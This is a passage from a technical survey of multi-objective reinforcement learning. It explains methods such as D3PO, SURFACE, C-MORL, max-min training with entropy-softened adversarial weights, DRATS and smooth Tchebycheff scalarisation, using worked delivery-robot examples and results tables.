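The usual approach weights the advantages first and then clips their sum. D3PO clips each objective separately and then applies the weights. Suppose an action gains 1 on speed and loses 1 on care, the weights are equal and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Weighting first gives an advantage of zero, so the action gets no push. Weighting last also gives no push while $\rho$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. If other updates raise $\rho$ above 1.2, clipping removes the push from speed but leaves the push from care, which lowers the action's probability again. Weighting last therefore resists large changes in the probability of actions the objectives disagree on. Ambadkar and colleagues confirm that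 the order makes no difference when no clipping occurs.

They report that weighting first cancels up to 65 per cent of the total size of the advantages, which they regard as lost information. Some of this cancellation is how a weighted sum should work. If an action helps speed exactly as much as it hurts care, an owner who weights the two equally has no reason to prefer it, so its weighted advantage should be zero.

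The second part of D3PO is a diversity term. For each $\mathbf{w}$, the algorithm adds a little random noise to get a nearby setting $\mathbf{w}'$ and penalises

$$\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{w}')\big) - \kappa\,\|\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}'\|_1\Big)^2$$

The second term sets a target for the KL divergence, proportional to the distance between the two sets of weights. This distance is the sum of the absolute changes in each weight. If the speed weight moves from 0.50 to 0.55, the care weight also changes by 0.05, so the distance is 0.1. With $\kappa = 1$, the target is also 0.1. A policy that behaves the same under both sets of weights has zero divergence and gets a penalty of 0.01. The penalty applies equally to policies that change too much.

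Ambadkar and colleagues tested D3PO on simulated walking robots, a building-control task with nine objectives and two smaller tasks with discrete actions. D3PO had the highest average hypervolume and expected utility on all eight tasks. On the walking robots, its hypervolume lead over the best competitor ranged from 12 per cent, on a hopping robot with two objectives, to more than threefold, on a four-legged robot with three. Ambadkar and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, giving each the same number of simulated steps. They calculate that, in the original papers, two of these methods used six to eight times their stated budgets, so the comparison favours methods that learn quickly.

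These totals combine the effect of the diversity term with those of the other components, so Ambadkar and colleagues also removed one component at a time, in shorter runs of 1.5 million steps. All three tasks have two objectives. Hypervolume is in units of 100,000, and the ranges across runs are as they reported.

| Task | Measure | Full D3PO | Without diversity term | With weights applied before clipping |
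|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Hypervolume | 3.76 ± 0.11 | 2.32 ± 0.05 | 1.50 ± 0.17 |
| Humanoid | Expected utility | 511 ± 9 | 383 ± 5 | 287 ± 22 |
| Hopper | Hypervolume | 1.30 ± 0.03 | 1.22 ± 0.06 | 1.23 ± 0.03 |
| Hopper | Expected utility | 247 ± 1 | 242 ± 5 | 238 ± 5 |
| Ant | Hypervolume | 1.91 ± 0.18 | 1.86 ± 0.07 | 1.53 ± 0.11 |
| Ant | Expected utility | 314 ± 21 | 309 ± 6 | 271 ± 13 |

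The diversity term made a large difference on Humanoid, a small one on Hopper and none beyond the noise on Ant. Without the term, the policy on Humanoid ended with a single point on its front. A single-point front has a sparsity of zero, the best possible value, even though it leaves no trade-offs to choose between. Sparsity was also better without the term on Hopper and Ant.

Applying the weights before clipping left Humanoid with a single point too, even with the diversity term active. The term acts on action probabilities in individual states, and it cannot make the resulting returns differ usefully. A single point on the front does not prove that the policy ignored its weights, because one behaviour may have dominated several others.

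Rownak and colleagues identify another way to lose the effect of the weights. Training often divides each objective's signal by its spread, so that an objective with large numbers does not drown out the rest. If $s_i$ is the spread for objective $i$, doing this before weighting replaces the intended weights with

$$\tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i/s_i}{\sum_j w_j/s_j}$$

Dividing each objective by its spread before applying the weights changes the weights' effect. If the spread is 0.5 for speed and 0.1 for care, equal weights act like (0.17, 0.83), and the distortion changes as the policy changes. Only settings with all the weight on one objective are certain to keep their meaning. When Rownak and colleagues moved this step ahead of the weighting, behaviour varied little with the weights, and the battery finished up to 0.3 percentage points above its permitted range. They retrained only once for this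 test.

D3PO does rescale each objective before weighting it, and it still produced wide fronts. The results are compatible, because a policy can cover the front well while matching its behaviours to the wrong weights. Hypervolume would not detect this mismatch, but expected utility would if the evaluator scores each behaviour under the weights the policy received, which is how Ambadkar and colleagues define expected utility for D3PO.

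### Whether behaviour should change in proportion to the weights

The delivery robot's best choice switches only once, from Careful to Fast at $w = 0.5$, but D3PO's target would require its behaviour to change at other weights too. If a robot with only these two actions chooses Fast 99 per cent of the time at $w = 0.75$, then to meet the target exactly with $\kappa = 1$, in steps of 0.05, it would have to choose Fast 92 per cent of the time at 0.70 and only 35 per cent of the time at 0.55. Its score at 0.55 would then be 0.485 instead of 0.55. By $w = 0.45$ the share of Fast is down to 2 per cent and cannot fall far enough to meet the target at 0.40, so the robot would have to choose Fast more often again, about 11 per cent of the time.

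In practice the penalty is only one part of the training objective, so training would balance it against the other parts. Walking robots also have continuous actions, such as the torque at each joint, which leave more room to vary. But the divergence measures changes relative to the randomness in the actions. If an action follows a normal distribution, shifting its mean by 0.45 standard deviations gives a divergence of 0.1. A policy with very little randomness can therefore meet the target with tiny changes that have no visible effect.

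The delivery robot example generalises. Kubo and colleagues point out that in any task with finitely many states and actions, the achievable return vectors form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. At least one corner always maximises a weighted sum of the returns. Typically the same corner stays best over a region of weights, then the best corner changes abruptly at the region's boundary, where all the points on an edge or face tie. If the owner's utility is linear, behaviour should therefore stay constant over some ranges of weights and jump between them.

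Kubo and colleagues get gradual change by using a different scalarisation. With $I_i$ an upper bound on the return for objective $i$, and $\tau$ a smoothing parameter, they maximise

$$-\tau \ln \sum_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\,(I_i - V_i)}{\tau}\Big)$$

When $\tau$ is close to zero, this amounts to making the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible. If the robot may mix Fast and Careful and the ideal is (1, 1), the best mixture chooses Fast with probability $w$, so behaviour now changes in proportion to the weights. At $w = 0.7$, however, this mixture has a weighted sum of 0.58, compared with 0.70 for Fast. The mixture suits an owner who dislikes a large shortfall on either objective, but not one who wants the highest weighted sum.

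For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove that each setting has a unique best return vector, which changes continuously as long as every weight stays above some minimum. The proof does not cover neural networks. On eight tasks with discrete actions, their main method had the best average hypervolume rank of the six methods compared (1.75). It also had the best average rank for expected utility, but its lead over the next method (3.12 versus 3.38) was well within the uncertainty.

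D3PO still trains on the weighted sum, so its proportional target can only be a practical aid. The other Humanoid results suggest that, at least on this task, some pressure to keep behaviours apart is enough and the exact proportion matters little. Hypervolume stayed between 3.71 and 3.76 when $\kappa$ was 0.1 or 1, and also when Ambadkar and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty a hundredfold. It fell to 3.20 at $\kappa = 10$ and to 2.50 at $\kappa = 0$, where the term penalises any difference in behaviour.

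### Evenly spread weights and unevenly spread outcomes

The second failure can occur even when the policy responds perfectly to its weights. Suppose the robot can adjust its driving continuously, and its best returns form a quarter of a circle, with speed² + care² = 1. The weighted sum is highest where the return vector points in the same direction as the weights:

$$\mathbf{f}(w) = \frac{(w,\ 1-w)}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

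The angle of this point, measured from the speed axis, is $\theta = \arctan\big((1-w)/w\big)$. Differentiating gives the rate at which the outcome moves along the arc as the weight changes:

$$\left|\frac{d\theta}{dw}\right| = \frac{1}{w^2+(1-w)^2}$$

This rate is 1 at the ends of the arc and 2 in the middle, so equal steps in $w$ produce solutions that are further apart in the middle, and fewer of them. The middle third of the arc, from 30 to 60 degrees, corresponds to speed weights between 0.366 and 0.634, and only 26.8 per cent of uniformly drawn weights fall in that range.

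To correct this, consider a small interval of weights of width $dw$. It receives a share $p(w)\,dw$ of the draws and covers a length $\|\mathbf{f}'(w)\|\,dw$ of the front, so the density of solutions along the front is $p(w)/\|\mathbf{f}'(w)\|$. If the designer wants this density to follow some profile $\vartheta$, which may favour certain parts of the front, the weights must have density

$$p(w) \ \propto\ \vartheta\big(\mathbf{f}(w)\big)\,\|\mathbf{f}'(w)\|$$

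Even coverage means that $\vartheta$ is constant. On the quarter circle, $p(w)$ is then proportional to $1/(w^2+(1-w)^2)$, which draws equal weights twice as often as extreme ones. This distribution has a differential entropy of −0.02, slightly below the uniform distribution's zero, so maximising weight entropy would bring back the uniform distribution and undo the correction.

With more than two objectives, the front is a surface, and area takes the place of length. Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen (2026), in *SURFACE*, use the general change-of-variables factor

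$$J(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sqrt{\det\!\big(D\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{w})^{\top} D\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{w})\big)}$$

Here $D\mathbf{f}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the returns with respect to $d-1$ independent weights. The determinant converts the area of a small region of weights into the area it covers on the front, and the constant $1/\sqrt{d}$ accounts for the simplex's tilt relative to the coordinate axes. The required density is proportional to $\vartheta(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{w}))\,J(\mathbf{w})$.

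Nobody knows $\mathbf{f}$ before training, so their algorithm, also called SURFACE, estimates it in rounds:

1. Place a fixed number of weight settings so that each represents an equal share of the current density.
2. Train a solution for each setting in parallel, starting from its solution in the previous round.
3. Fit a smooth surface through the resulting returns and calculate $J$ from it.
4. Multiply $J$ by the desired profile, rescale the product into a density, blend it with the previous density and begin again.

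On the quarter circle, the speed weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give solutions separated by angles of 18.4, 26.6, 26.6 and 18.4 degrees. A simple version of the update redistributes the weights according to the straight-line distances between neighbouring solutions. One round moves 0.25 to 0.288 and 0.75 to 0.712, which changes the angles to 22.0, 23.0, 23.0 and 22.0 degrees.

Under smoothness assumptions, Jiang and colleagues prove that the mismatch shrinks steadily to a floor of order $N^{-2/(d-1)}$, where $N$ is the number of weight settings and $d$ is the number of objectives. Halving the floor takes twice as many settings with three objectives but nearly six times as many with six. On a test problem with a known and severely distorted front, the largest deviation of any region from its equal share was 8.9 for evenly spaced weights and below 0.79 for SURFACE. Using the exact $J$ reduced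 it to 0.03, so most of the remaining error came from estimating the surface.

Across their standard optimisation benchmarks, SURFACE reduced this imbalance by a median of 36 per cent compared with evenly spaced weights and the same solver. They also tried three small reinforcement-learning tasks:

| Task | Objectives | Imbalance, even weights | Imbalance, SURFACE | Hypervolume, even weights | Hypervolume, SURFACE |
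|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 1.069 | 0.249 | 1.041 | 1.043 |
| Resource Gathering | 3 | 0.454 | 0.392 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Fruit Tree | 6 | 1.023 | 0.943 | 0.068 | 0.069 |

The gain was large only on the task with two objectives. On Resource Gathering, the comparison evolutionary algorithms reached hypervolumes of 0.951 to 1.279, around ten times SURFACE's, although their solutions were less evenly spread. Redistributing the weights changes where solutions fall on the front that the solver can reach, but it does not improve the solver.

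The correction also works only if outcomes change smoothly with the weights. The original delivery robot has only two outcomes under a weighted sum, so no density over $w$ can produce outcomes between them. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Jiang and colleagues add a KL penalty to the policy, which makes abrupt switches between outcomes gradual but lowers the return somewhat. What counts as even coverage also depends on the choice of units, because measuring speed in different units stretches the front. A designer who knows how common each preference is among users may do better to draw weights at those frequencies, even if the outcomes bunch together.

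### Filling gaps with constraints

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, look for gaps in the front itself and fill them by constrained optimisation. Their method, C-MORL, keeps a set of separate policies. It first trains a few in parallel, each with its own fixed weights. It then calculates a crowd distance for each policy, which is the gap between the neighbours on either side in each objective, divided by that objective's range and summed over all objectives. A high value means that part of the front is sparse.

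From each policy in a sparse area, C-MORL improves one objective $l$ at a time while requiring the others to stay above set thresholds:

$$\max_{\pi} V_l^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi} \ge b_i \ \text{ for every } i \ne l$$

In the original robot example, suppose we start from Careful and maximise speed while keeping care at 0.3 or more. If the robot must commit to one choice, it picks Middling, which no weighted sum can select. If it can mix choices, it picks Fast for 70 per cent of deliveries and Careful for the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is on the Pareto front if each threshold is at least as high as the next lower value already found for that objective.

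To solve these problems, the method adds $\log(m)/t$ to the objective for each threshold, where $m$ is the margin above the threshold and $t$ is a constant. The logarithm falls steeply as the margin approaches zero, which keeps the policy inside the limits. Its slope acts as a reward weight of $1/(tm)$. With $t = 20$, a margin of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.5, and a margin of 0.01 gives a weight of 5. The method therefore still uses reward weights, which the constraints set at each step.

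When a user supplies $\mathbf{w}$, C-MORL returns the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. For the robot, that rule would never return Middling, so the extra policy helps only an owner who chooses from the set in some other way. When a task's front is smoothly curved, newly found policies can have the highest weighted sum for weights the first stage did not try.

Liu and colleagues report that C-MORL achieved up to 35 per cent more hypervolume and 9 per cent more expected utility than earlier methods, on tasks with as many as nine objectives. Later comparisons with smaller training budgets are less favourable. In Ambadkar and colleagues' tests, C-MORL reached about a fifth of D3PO's hypervolume on the two-objective Ant task, but came within 2 per cent of D3PO's expected utility on the nine-objective building task. Kubo and colleagues gave every method two million steps on their eight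 discrete tasks. Among the six methods, C-MORL had the best average rank for sparsity, at 2.38, but its average rank for hypervolume was 4.12.

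## Training against worst-case weights, softened by entropy

A designer who doesn't know which weights users will want, and has no user to supply them, can train the policy against the worst-case adversary, who puts all the weight on the policy's weakest objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \;=\; \max_{\pi}\ \min_{i}\ V_i^{\pi}$$

This is max-min multi-objective learning. Park and colleagues use linear programming to show that the designer can also approach this problem by finding the weights at which the best achievable score, $V^*(\mathbf{w})$, is lowest. For the delivery robot, the lowest value is 0.5, at equal weights, which is the same score the coin flip guarantees.

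An unrestricted adversary makes training difficult. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) describes three problems that arise when one agent learns many tasks: the weakest task changes abruptly, training on one task at a time neglects the others, and return estimates are noisy for tasks the agent rarely practises. The first two problems also affect reward weights. The usual remedy is to penalise the adversary for moving away from equal weights.

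### The soft minimum

Suppose there are $d$ objectives, and the adversary pays $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from equal weights. It now minimises

$$\sum_i w_i V_i + \alpha \sum_i w_i \ln (d\,w_i)$$

The weights must add up to 1, so at the minimum the derivative with respect to each weight has the same value:

$$V_i + \alpha\big(\ln(d\,w_i) + 1\big) = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $w_i$ gives

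$$w_i = \frac{e^{-V_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{-V_j/\alpha}}$$

Substituting these weights into the adversary's objective gives the policy's score, called the soft minimum:

$$S_\alpha(\mathbf{V}) = -\alpha \ln\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i e^{-V_i/\alpha}\Big)$$

The quantity in brackets is an average of $d$ positive terms, so it is at most the largest term, $e^{-V_{\min}/\alpha}$, and at least $1/d$ of that term. The soft minimum therefore lies between the true minimum and the true minimum plus $\alpha \ln d$.

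For a policy with returns of 2, 5 and 9:

| $\alpha$ | Adversary's weights | Entropy of the weights | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.05, 0.00) | 0.20 | 3.05 |
| 5 | (0.56, 0.31, 0.14) | 0.96 | 4.57 |
| 50 | (0.36, 0.34, 0.31) | 1.10 | 5.25 |

The first row is almost the pure worst case, and the last is close to the plain average of 5.33. The soft minimum never exceeds the average, because the adversary can always choose equal weights, which carry no penalty.

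The same bound applies to training, so the policy with the highest soft minimum has a lowest return at most $\alpha \ln d$ below the best achievable lowest return. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus lowers every score by $\alpha \ln d$ and changes nothing else.

The entropy here is that of a single weight vector, whereas weight entropy measures the spread of a distribution $p(\mathbf{w})$. The two are equal if the adversary draws one objective at random, with the vector's entries as probabilities, and gives it all the weight. A policy that doesn't take the weights as input is affected only by their mean, which is the original vector, so the draw has the same effect on it as the vector would.

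### Updating the weights without cycling

The formula gives the adversary's best reply to a fixed policy, but the policy changes during training, and the two may never settle if they keep reacting to each other. Suppose the robot, choosing only between Fast and Careful, picks Fast slightly more than half the time. Care is then the weaker objective, so the adversary puts more weight on it. The robot shifts towards Careful and overshoots, the adversary moves weight back to speed, and the cycle repeats. With simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, each step moves the robot's probability of choosing Fast and the adversary's weight on speed, taken as a pair, about 2 per cent further from the solution at (0.5, 0.5), until one of them reaches 0 or 1.

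Adding entropy with a strength of 0.1 to both sides reverses this. Near the solution, each step now brings the pair about 2 per cent closer. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, prove a general version for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In their method, magnetic mirror descent, the adversary's update is

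$$w_i \ \leftarrow\ \frac{1}{Z}\big(w_i\, e^{-\eta V_i}\big)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $Z$ makes the new weights add up to 1. The exponential lowers the weights of objectives with high returns, while the exponent, which is below 1, makes the weights more equal. For the returns (2, 5, 9) with $\alpha = 5$ and $\eta = 0.2$, equal weights become (0.45, 0.33, 0.22) after one update and (0.50, 0.32, 0.18) after two, approaching (0.56, 0.31, 0.14).

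When both players use such an update, the remaining error, measured by a divergence, shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\alpha\eta$ per step, as long as $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the size of the largest payoff. A weaker penalty therefore requires smaller steps. At the largest permitted step size, halving a small $\alpha$ roughly quadruples the number of steps needed. The theorem covers games that the players can write out in full, but not neural-network policies.

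The settled point solves a slightly different game. *The Harder Path* (2026) bounds this point's exploitability, meaning how much the players could still gain in the original game by changing their strategies. The bound is proportional to the strength of the penalty. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that with a fixed penalty, some exploitability generally remains however long training lasts. It also reports that there is no known proof that magnetic mirror descent converges if the designer gradually reduces the penalty.

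### Entropy on actions or on weights

Max-min methods use entropy in two places, with different results. The earlier variant of the robot, in which Careful earns only 0.25 for care, shows the difference. Leave out Middling, and let the strength of either entropy be 0.1:

| | No entropy | Entropy on actions | Entropy on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Share of Fast | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
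| Return for speed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Return for care | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Entropy on actions changes the weights but leaves the behaviour at the max-min solution. Entropy on weights is meant to spread them, but until $\alpha$ exceeds 0.72 it changes only the robot's behaviour. The robot mixes Fast and Careful only if they score equally under the adversary's weights, which fixes the weight on speed at 0.2. With the entropy term, the adversary chooses such uneven weights only if the returns differ, so the robot's mixture shifts until they differ enough. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.72, the weights start to even out, but by then the robot always chooses Fast and its return for care is zero.

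The 2024 method from Park and colleagues applies entropy only to actions. This breaks ties between policies and also helps the search for the weights. Without action entropy, $V^*(\mathbf{w})$ is piecewise linear, and its slope jumps where the pieces meet. For the original robot, the slope jumps from −1 to 1 at $w = 0.5$. Action entropy makes the slope change smoothly with the weights.

To estimate the slope, the algorithm makes about 20 copies of its value network, trains each briefly under slightly different weights, and fits a straight line to the resulting scores. In a maze with one item of the first type and three of the second, the agent collected on average 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second, while an agent trained on the average reward collected 0.76 and 2.56. At a simulated crossroads with heavier traffic from the north and south, the worst direction scored −1455,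 compared with −2397 under training on the average reward. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. Their entropy is 1.26 out of a possible 1.39, although nothing in the method rewards a spread of weights.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025) regularise both the policy and the adversary. Their first algorithm, ERAM, adds action entropy for the policy and entropy on the weight vector for the adversary, whose update is the one given above. They prove that the latest policy and weights converge, so neither needs to be averaged over training. The proof requires the policy to learn faster than the weights. ERAM doesn't need copies of the network, which reduces the number of parameters trained per update from 274,000 to 13,700.

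The second algorithm from Byeon and colleagues, ARAM, replaces equal weights with a changing reference $\mathbf{c}$. This reference favours objectives whose rewards tend to be high when the weakest objective's rewards are high. The adversary's best reply becomes proportional to $c_i e^{-V_i/\alpha}$. With returns (2, 5, 9), $\alpha = 5$ and a reference of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the weights are (0.77, 0.08, 0.15), so the third objective gets more weight than the second despite its higher return. ARAM is meant to improve related objectives together rather than only the weakest.

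### Max-min learning with constraints

A city may want to shorten the longest wait at a junction while keeping total emissions below a limit. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, handle both aims in one problem. This team overlaps with the 2024 one and also puts its entropy on actions. If constraint $l$ requires a return of at least $b_l$, the problem is

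$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\ \lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[\,V^*_\beta(\mathbf{w}, \lambda) - \sum_l \lambda_l b_l\,\Big]$$

where $V^*_\beta$ is the highest achievable total of two parts. One is the return from the combined reward, in which each objective has weight $w_i$ and each constraint has multiplier $\lambda_l$. The other is the action entropy times $\beta$. The $w_i$ add up to 1, while the multipliers can take any non-negative value.

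The algorithm alternates between the policy and the weights:

1. Hold $\mathbf{w}$ and $\lambda$ fixed, and estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of each action under the combined reward, until the estimates stop changing.
2. Choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$.
3. Measure this policy's return on every objective and every constraint.
4. Subtract $\eta V_i$ from each weight, and subtract $\eta$ times the margin over the limit from each multiplier.
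5. Move the weights to the nearest point on the simplex, and set any negative multiplier to zero.

Step 4 uses the exact slope of the problem. Park, Nam and colleagues prove that this slope consists of the current policy's returns and margins, so their method doesn't need the network copies used in the 2024 method. If the robot has equal weights of (0.5, 0.5) and returns of (0.9, 0.1), a step of 0.1 lowers the weights to (0.41, 0.49). Step 5 then restores their sum to 1, giving (0.46, 0.54), so the weaker objective gains weight.

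Adding action entropy with coefficient $\beta$ changes the best max-min value by at most $\beta \ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This is because entropy in one state can't exceed $\ln|A|$, and the discount factors sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the gap is at most 1.4. For comparison, a reward of 1 per step is worth 100 at this discount.

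For finite numbers of states and actions, the distance from the best weights and multipliers after $m$ rounds is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\sigma}{L}\Big)^m \times \text{initial distance} \;+\; \text{a constant} \times \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in step 1, and $\sigma$ and $L$ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the problem. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every constraint by some margin. It also assumes that the policy visits at least one state where no weights, except all zeros, make all the actions equally good. This second assumption fails if Fast and Careful are the only actions, because they tie at equal weights. It holds once Middling is added.

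The second assumption requires more actions than objectives and constraints combined. A traffic light with 16 lanes and one emissions limit would need at least 18 settings. Park, Nam and colleagues separately analyse the case without this assumption and rely on that analysis for their larger tasks. The theorem's step size is also very conservative. It is about three billionths with two objectives, one constraint, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

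On small random problems with known solutions, the method's error was 0.004, compared with 0.325 for max-min training that ignored the constraints and 0.657 for constrained training on the average reward. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.03 lowered the error from 0.061 to 0.004, but reducing it further to 0.001 raised the error to 0.021. Park, Nam and colleagues suggest that at small $\beta$ the method converges too slowly to finish in the fixed number of rounds.

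They then tried three larger simulations. In the first, the objectives were the comfort of a building's lower, middle and upper floors, with a limit on power. In the second, a four-legged robot had to move in two directions, one of them slowed by friction, with a limit on control effort. The third was a 16-lane traffic junction, with a limit on emissions. The table gives the cost and the lowest return for each, averaged over five runs.

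| Method | Building: cost (limit 180) | Building: lowest return | Robot: cost (limit 50) | Robot: lowest return | Traffic: cost (limit 70,000) | Traffic: lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 203.7 | 641.5 | 275.3 | 98.8 | 77,757 | −20,434 |
| Average reward with a multiplier | 171.4 | 620.9 | 47.8 | 83.0 | 67,887 | −27,830 |
| Max-min, 2024 method | 202.1 | 653.6 | 111.7 | 92.7 | 73,162 | −21,527 |
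| ARAM | 276.9 | 664.3 | 620.7 | 101.3 | 88,748 | −19,700 |
| Constrained max-min | 178.7 | 639.8 | 28.3 | 92.2 | 69,147 | −25,229 |

Only the two methods that handle constraints stayed within the limits. Of these, constrained max-min had the better lowest return on every task. The improvement was 3 per cent on the building task and 11 per cent on the robot task, and the worst lane's waiting score fell by 9 per cent. Learning the weights seems to help only modestly on the building task. When Park, Nam and colleagues kept the weights equal, the lowest comfort score fell from 639.8 to 626.7 and power use hardly changed.

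ARAM had the highest return on the weakest objective in all three tasks, but also the highest costs, which it was not trained to limit. Training on the plain average beat the 2024 max-min method on the robot and traffic tasks, even on the weakest objective. Choosing the right criterion may therefore matter less than using a learning algorithm that works well on the task.

### Weights over tasks

DRATS, the method of Corrado and colleagues, puts the penalty on the weights themselves. Its weights are the probabilities that the agent practises each of $k$ tasks. The agent knows which task it faces, so it can behave differently in each one, whereas in the max-min problems above a single behaviour has to serve all the objectives.

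DRATS gives each task a reference return that represents good performance, and the return gap $g_i$ is how far the agent falls short of it. The adversary favours tasks with large gaps, but a KL penalty discourages it from moving away from equal probabilities, so its best response is proportional to $e^{g_i/\alpha}$. This is the soft-minimum formula applied to return gaps. DRATS moves towards these probabilities with a multiplicative update and keeps each one above a small minimum.

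Corrado and colleagues prove that the largest average gap over training comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Their penalty corresponds to $\alpha = \epsilon/(2\ln k)$. Softening adds at most $\alpha \ln k$ to the error, which is half of the permitted $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the policy's learning algorithm does nearly as well over time as the best fixed policy. Gradient descent has this guarantee for convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

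On six simulated movement tasks, DRATS was the only method to learn both of the hardest, Ant and Humanoid. It gave Ant 40 to 70 per cent of the practice for the first 50 million steps. The other methods gave Ant about 30 per cent for most of training and made no progress on it. One alternative, which favours tasks on which the agent is improving fastest, neglected Humanoid because early progress there is slow. On 50 robot-arm tasks, DRATS practised the hard tasks two to three times as often as the alternatives and ended with much higher returns on them.

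Corrado and colleagues also compared two ways of prioritising tasks. The agent either practised some tasks more often than others, or practised all tasks equally while the update weighted them differently. The first method needed less data. Only the second is possible when one episode has several objectives, because every action produces rewards for all of them.

### Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation

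The scalarisation that Kubo and colleagues use, a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall, is known as smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. It relies on the same entropy device. Let $G_i$ be the shortfall on objective $i$, and let $\nu_i$ be the importance that the user gives it. Then

$$\alpha \ln \sum_i e^{\nu_i G_i/\alpha} \;=\; \max_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\sum_i w_i \nu_i G_i - \alpha \sum_i w_i \ln w_i\Big]$$

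The left side is the smooth Tchebycheff score, which the policy is trained to minimize. On the right, an adversary chooses weights to maximize the weighted sum of shortfalls plus a bonus for the weights' entropy. The proof is the soft-minimum derivation with the signs reversed. Kubo and colleagues' smoothing parameter $\tau$ is therefore the strength of this entropy bonus. The user's $\nu_i$ remain fixed.

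In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) build a constrained algorithm on the right-hand side. They measure each objective's shortfall from the best return any safe policy can achieve on it, plus a small constant. They prove that varying the $\nu_i$ over positive values reaches every safe Pareto-optimal policy, and that all the best policies for a given setting of the $\nu_i$ have the same returns. Removing the unsafe policies from the ordinary Pareto front can miss some of these safe policies, because a safe policy dominated only by unsafe ones is not on that front.

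The algorithm starts with a known policy that meets every limit by some margin. If a new candidate might break a limit, the algorithm picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode. For example, if the limit is 0.5, the safe policy averages 0.2 and the candidate could average as much as 0.6, it follows the safe policy in a quarter of episodes, which keeps the overall average to at most 0.5. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Li and colleagues prove that with high probability every policy used in learning meets the limits in expectation. Their bound on the distance from the best score falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ episodes, but halving the safe policy's margin roughly quadruples the bound's main term. The algorithm also has to run an extra policy for each objective to learn what it can safely achieve.

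### Reward scales and hopeless objectives

The max-min answer depends on the units of the rewards. If the designer multiplies the original robot's care reward by ten, equalising the two returns means choosing Fast for 91 per cent of deliveries instead of half. A weighted sum is also sensitive to units, but there the designer can compensate by adjusting the weights, whereas in max-min training the adversary sets them. The strength $\alpha$ also has the units of the returns, so the same value may produce a weak adversary in one task and a strong one in another.

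Park, Nam and colleagues avoid most of this by limiting their method to objectives of the same kind, such as the comfort of different floors or the waiting times in different lanes. Even then, there may be one objective that no policy can improve. Suppose the robot has a third objective that earns −1 whatever it does. The lowest return is then −1 for every policy, so a pure max-min criterion can't choose between policies, and the adversary puts all its weight on that third objective.

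Softening helps, though less than it first appears. The third objective adds the same constant to the sum inside the soft minimum for every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking. However, it can weaken the training signal for speed and care. With returns of (0.5, 0.5, −1), those two objectives together get 31 per cent of the weight at $\alpha = 1$ but less than a millionth at $\alpha = 0.1$, where noise would drown out any useful update.

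Measuring each objective's shortfall from its best achievable return addresses the problem more directly. If the best possible value of the third objective is −1, its shortfall is zero and the adversary no longer favours it. Using shortfalls can also change which of the other objectives the adversary targets. For returns of (2, 5, 9), the plain adversary targets the first objective. If the best achievable returns are (3, 10, 10), the shortfalls are 1, 5 and 1, and at $\alpha = 1$ the second objective gets 96 per cent of the weight. DRATS also divides each gap by the difference between the reference return and the return of random behaviour, which removes the units.

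All this requires knowing what return is achievable on each task. DRATS usually takes the highest return seen so far as its reference, so a task where the agent is stuck at a low return can look almost solved. For the robot-arm tasks, Corrado and colleagues therefore start with the highest conceivable return and lower it only once the agent succeeds more than half the time. An impossible task would then keep a large gap, and the agent would keep practicing it.

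Rescaling also involves a value judgement, because dividing by the achievable range treats a tenth of that range as equally important for every objective. That may be reasonable for comfort on different floors, but a tenth of the range in speed and a tenth of the range in care need not matter equally to the robot's owner.

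## Meeting constraints by mixing weights

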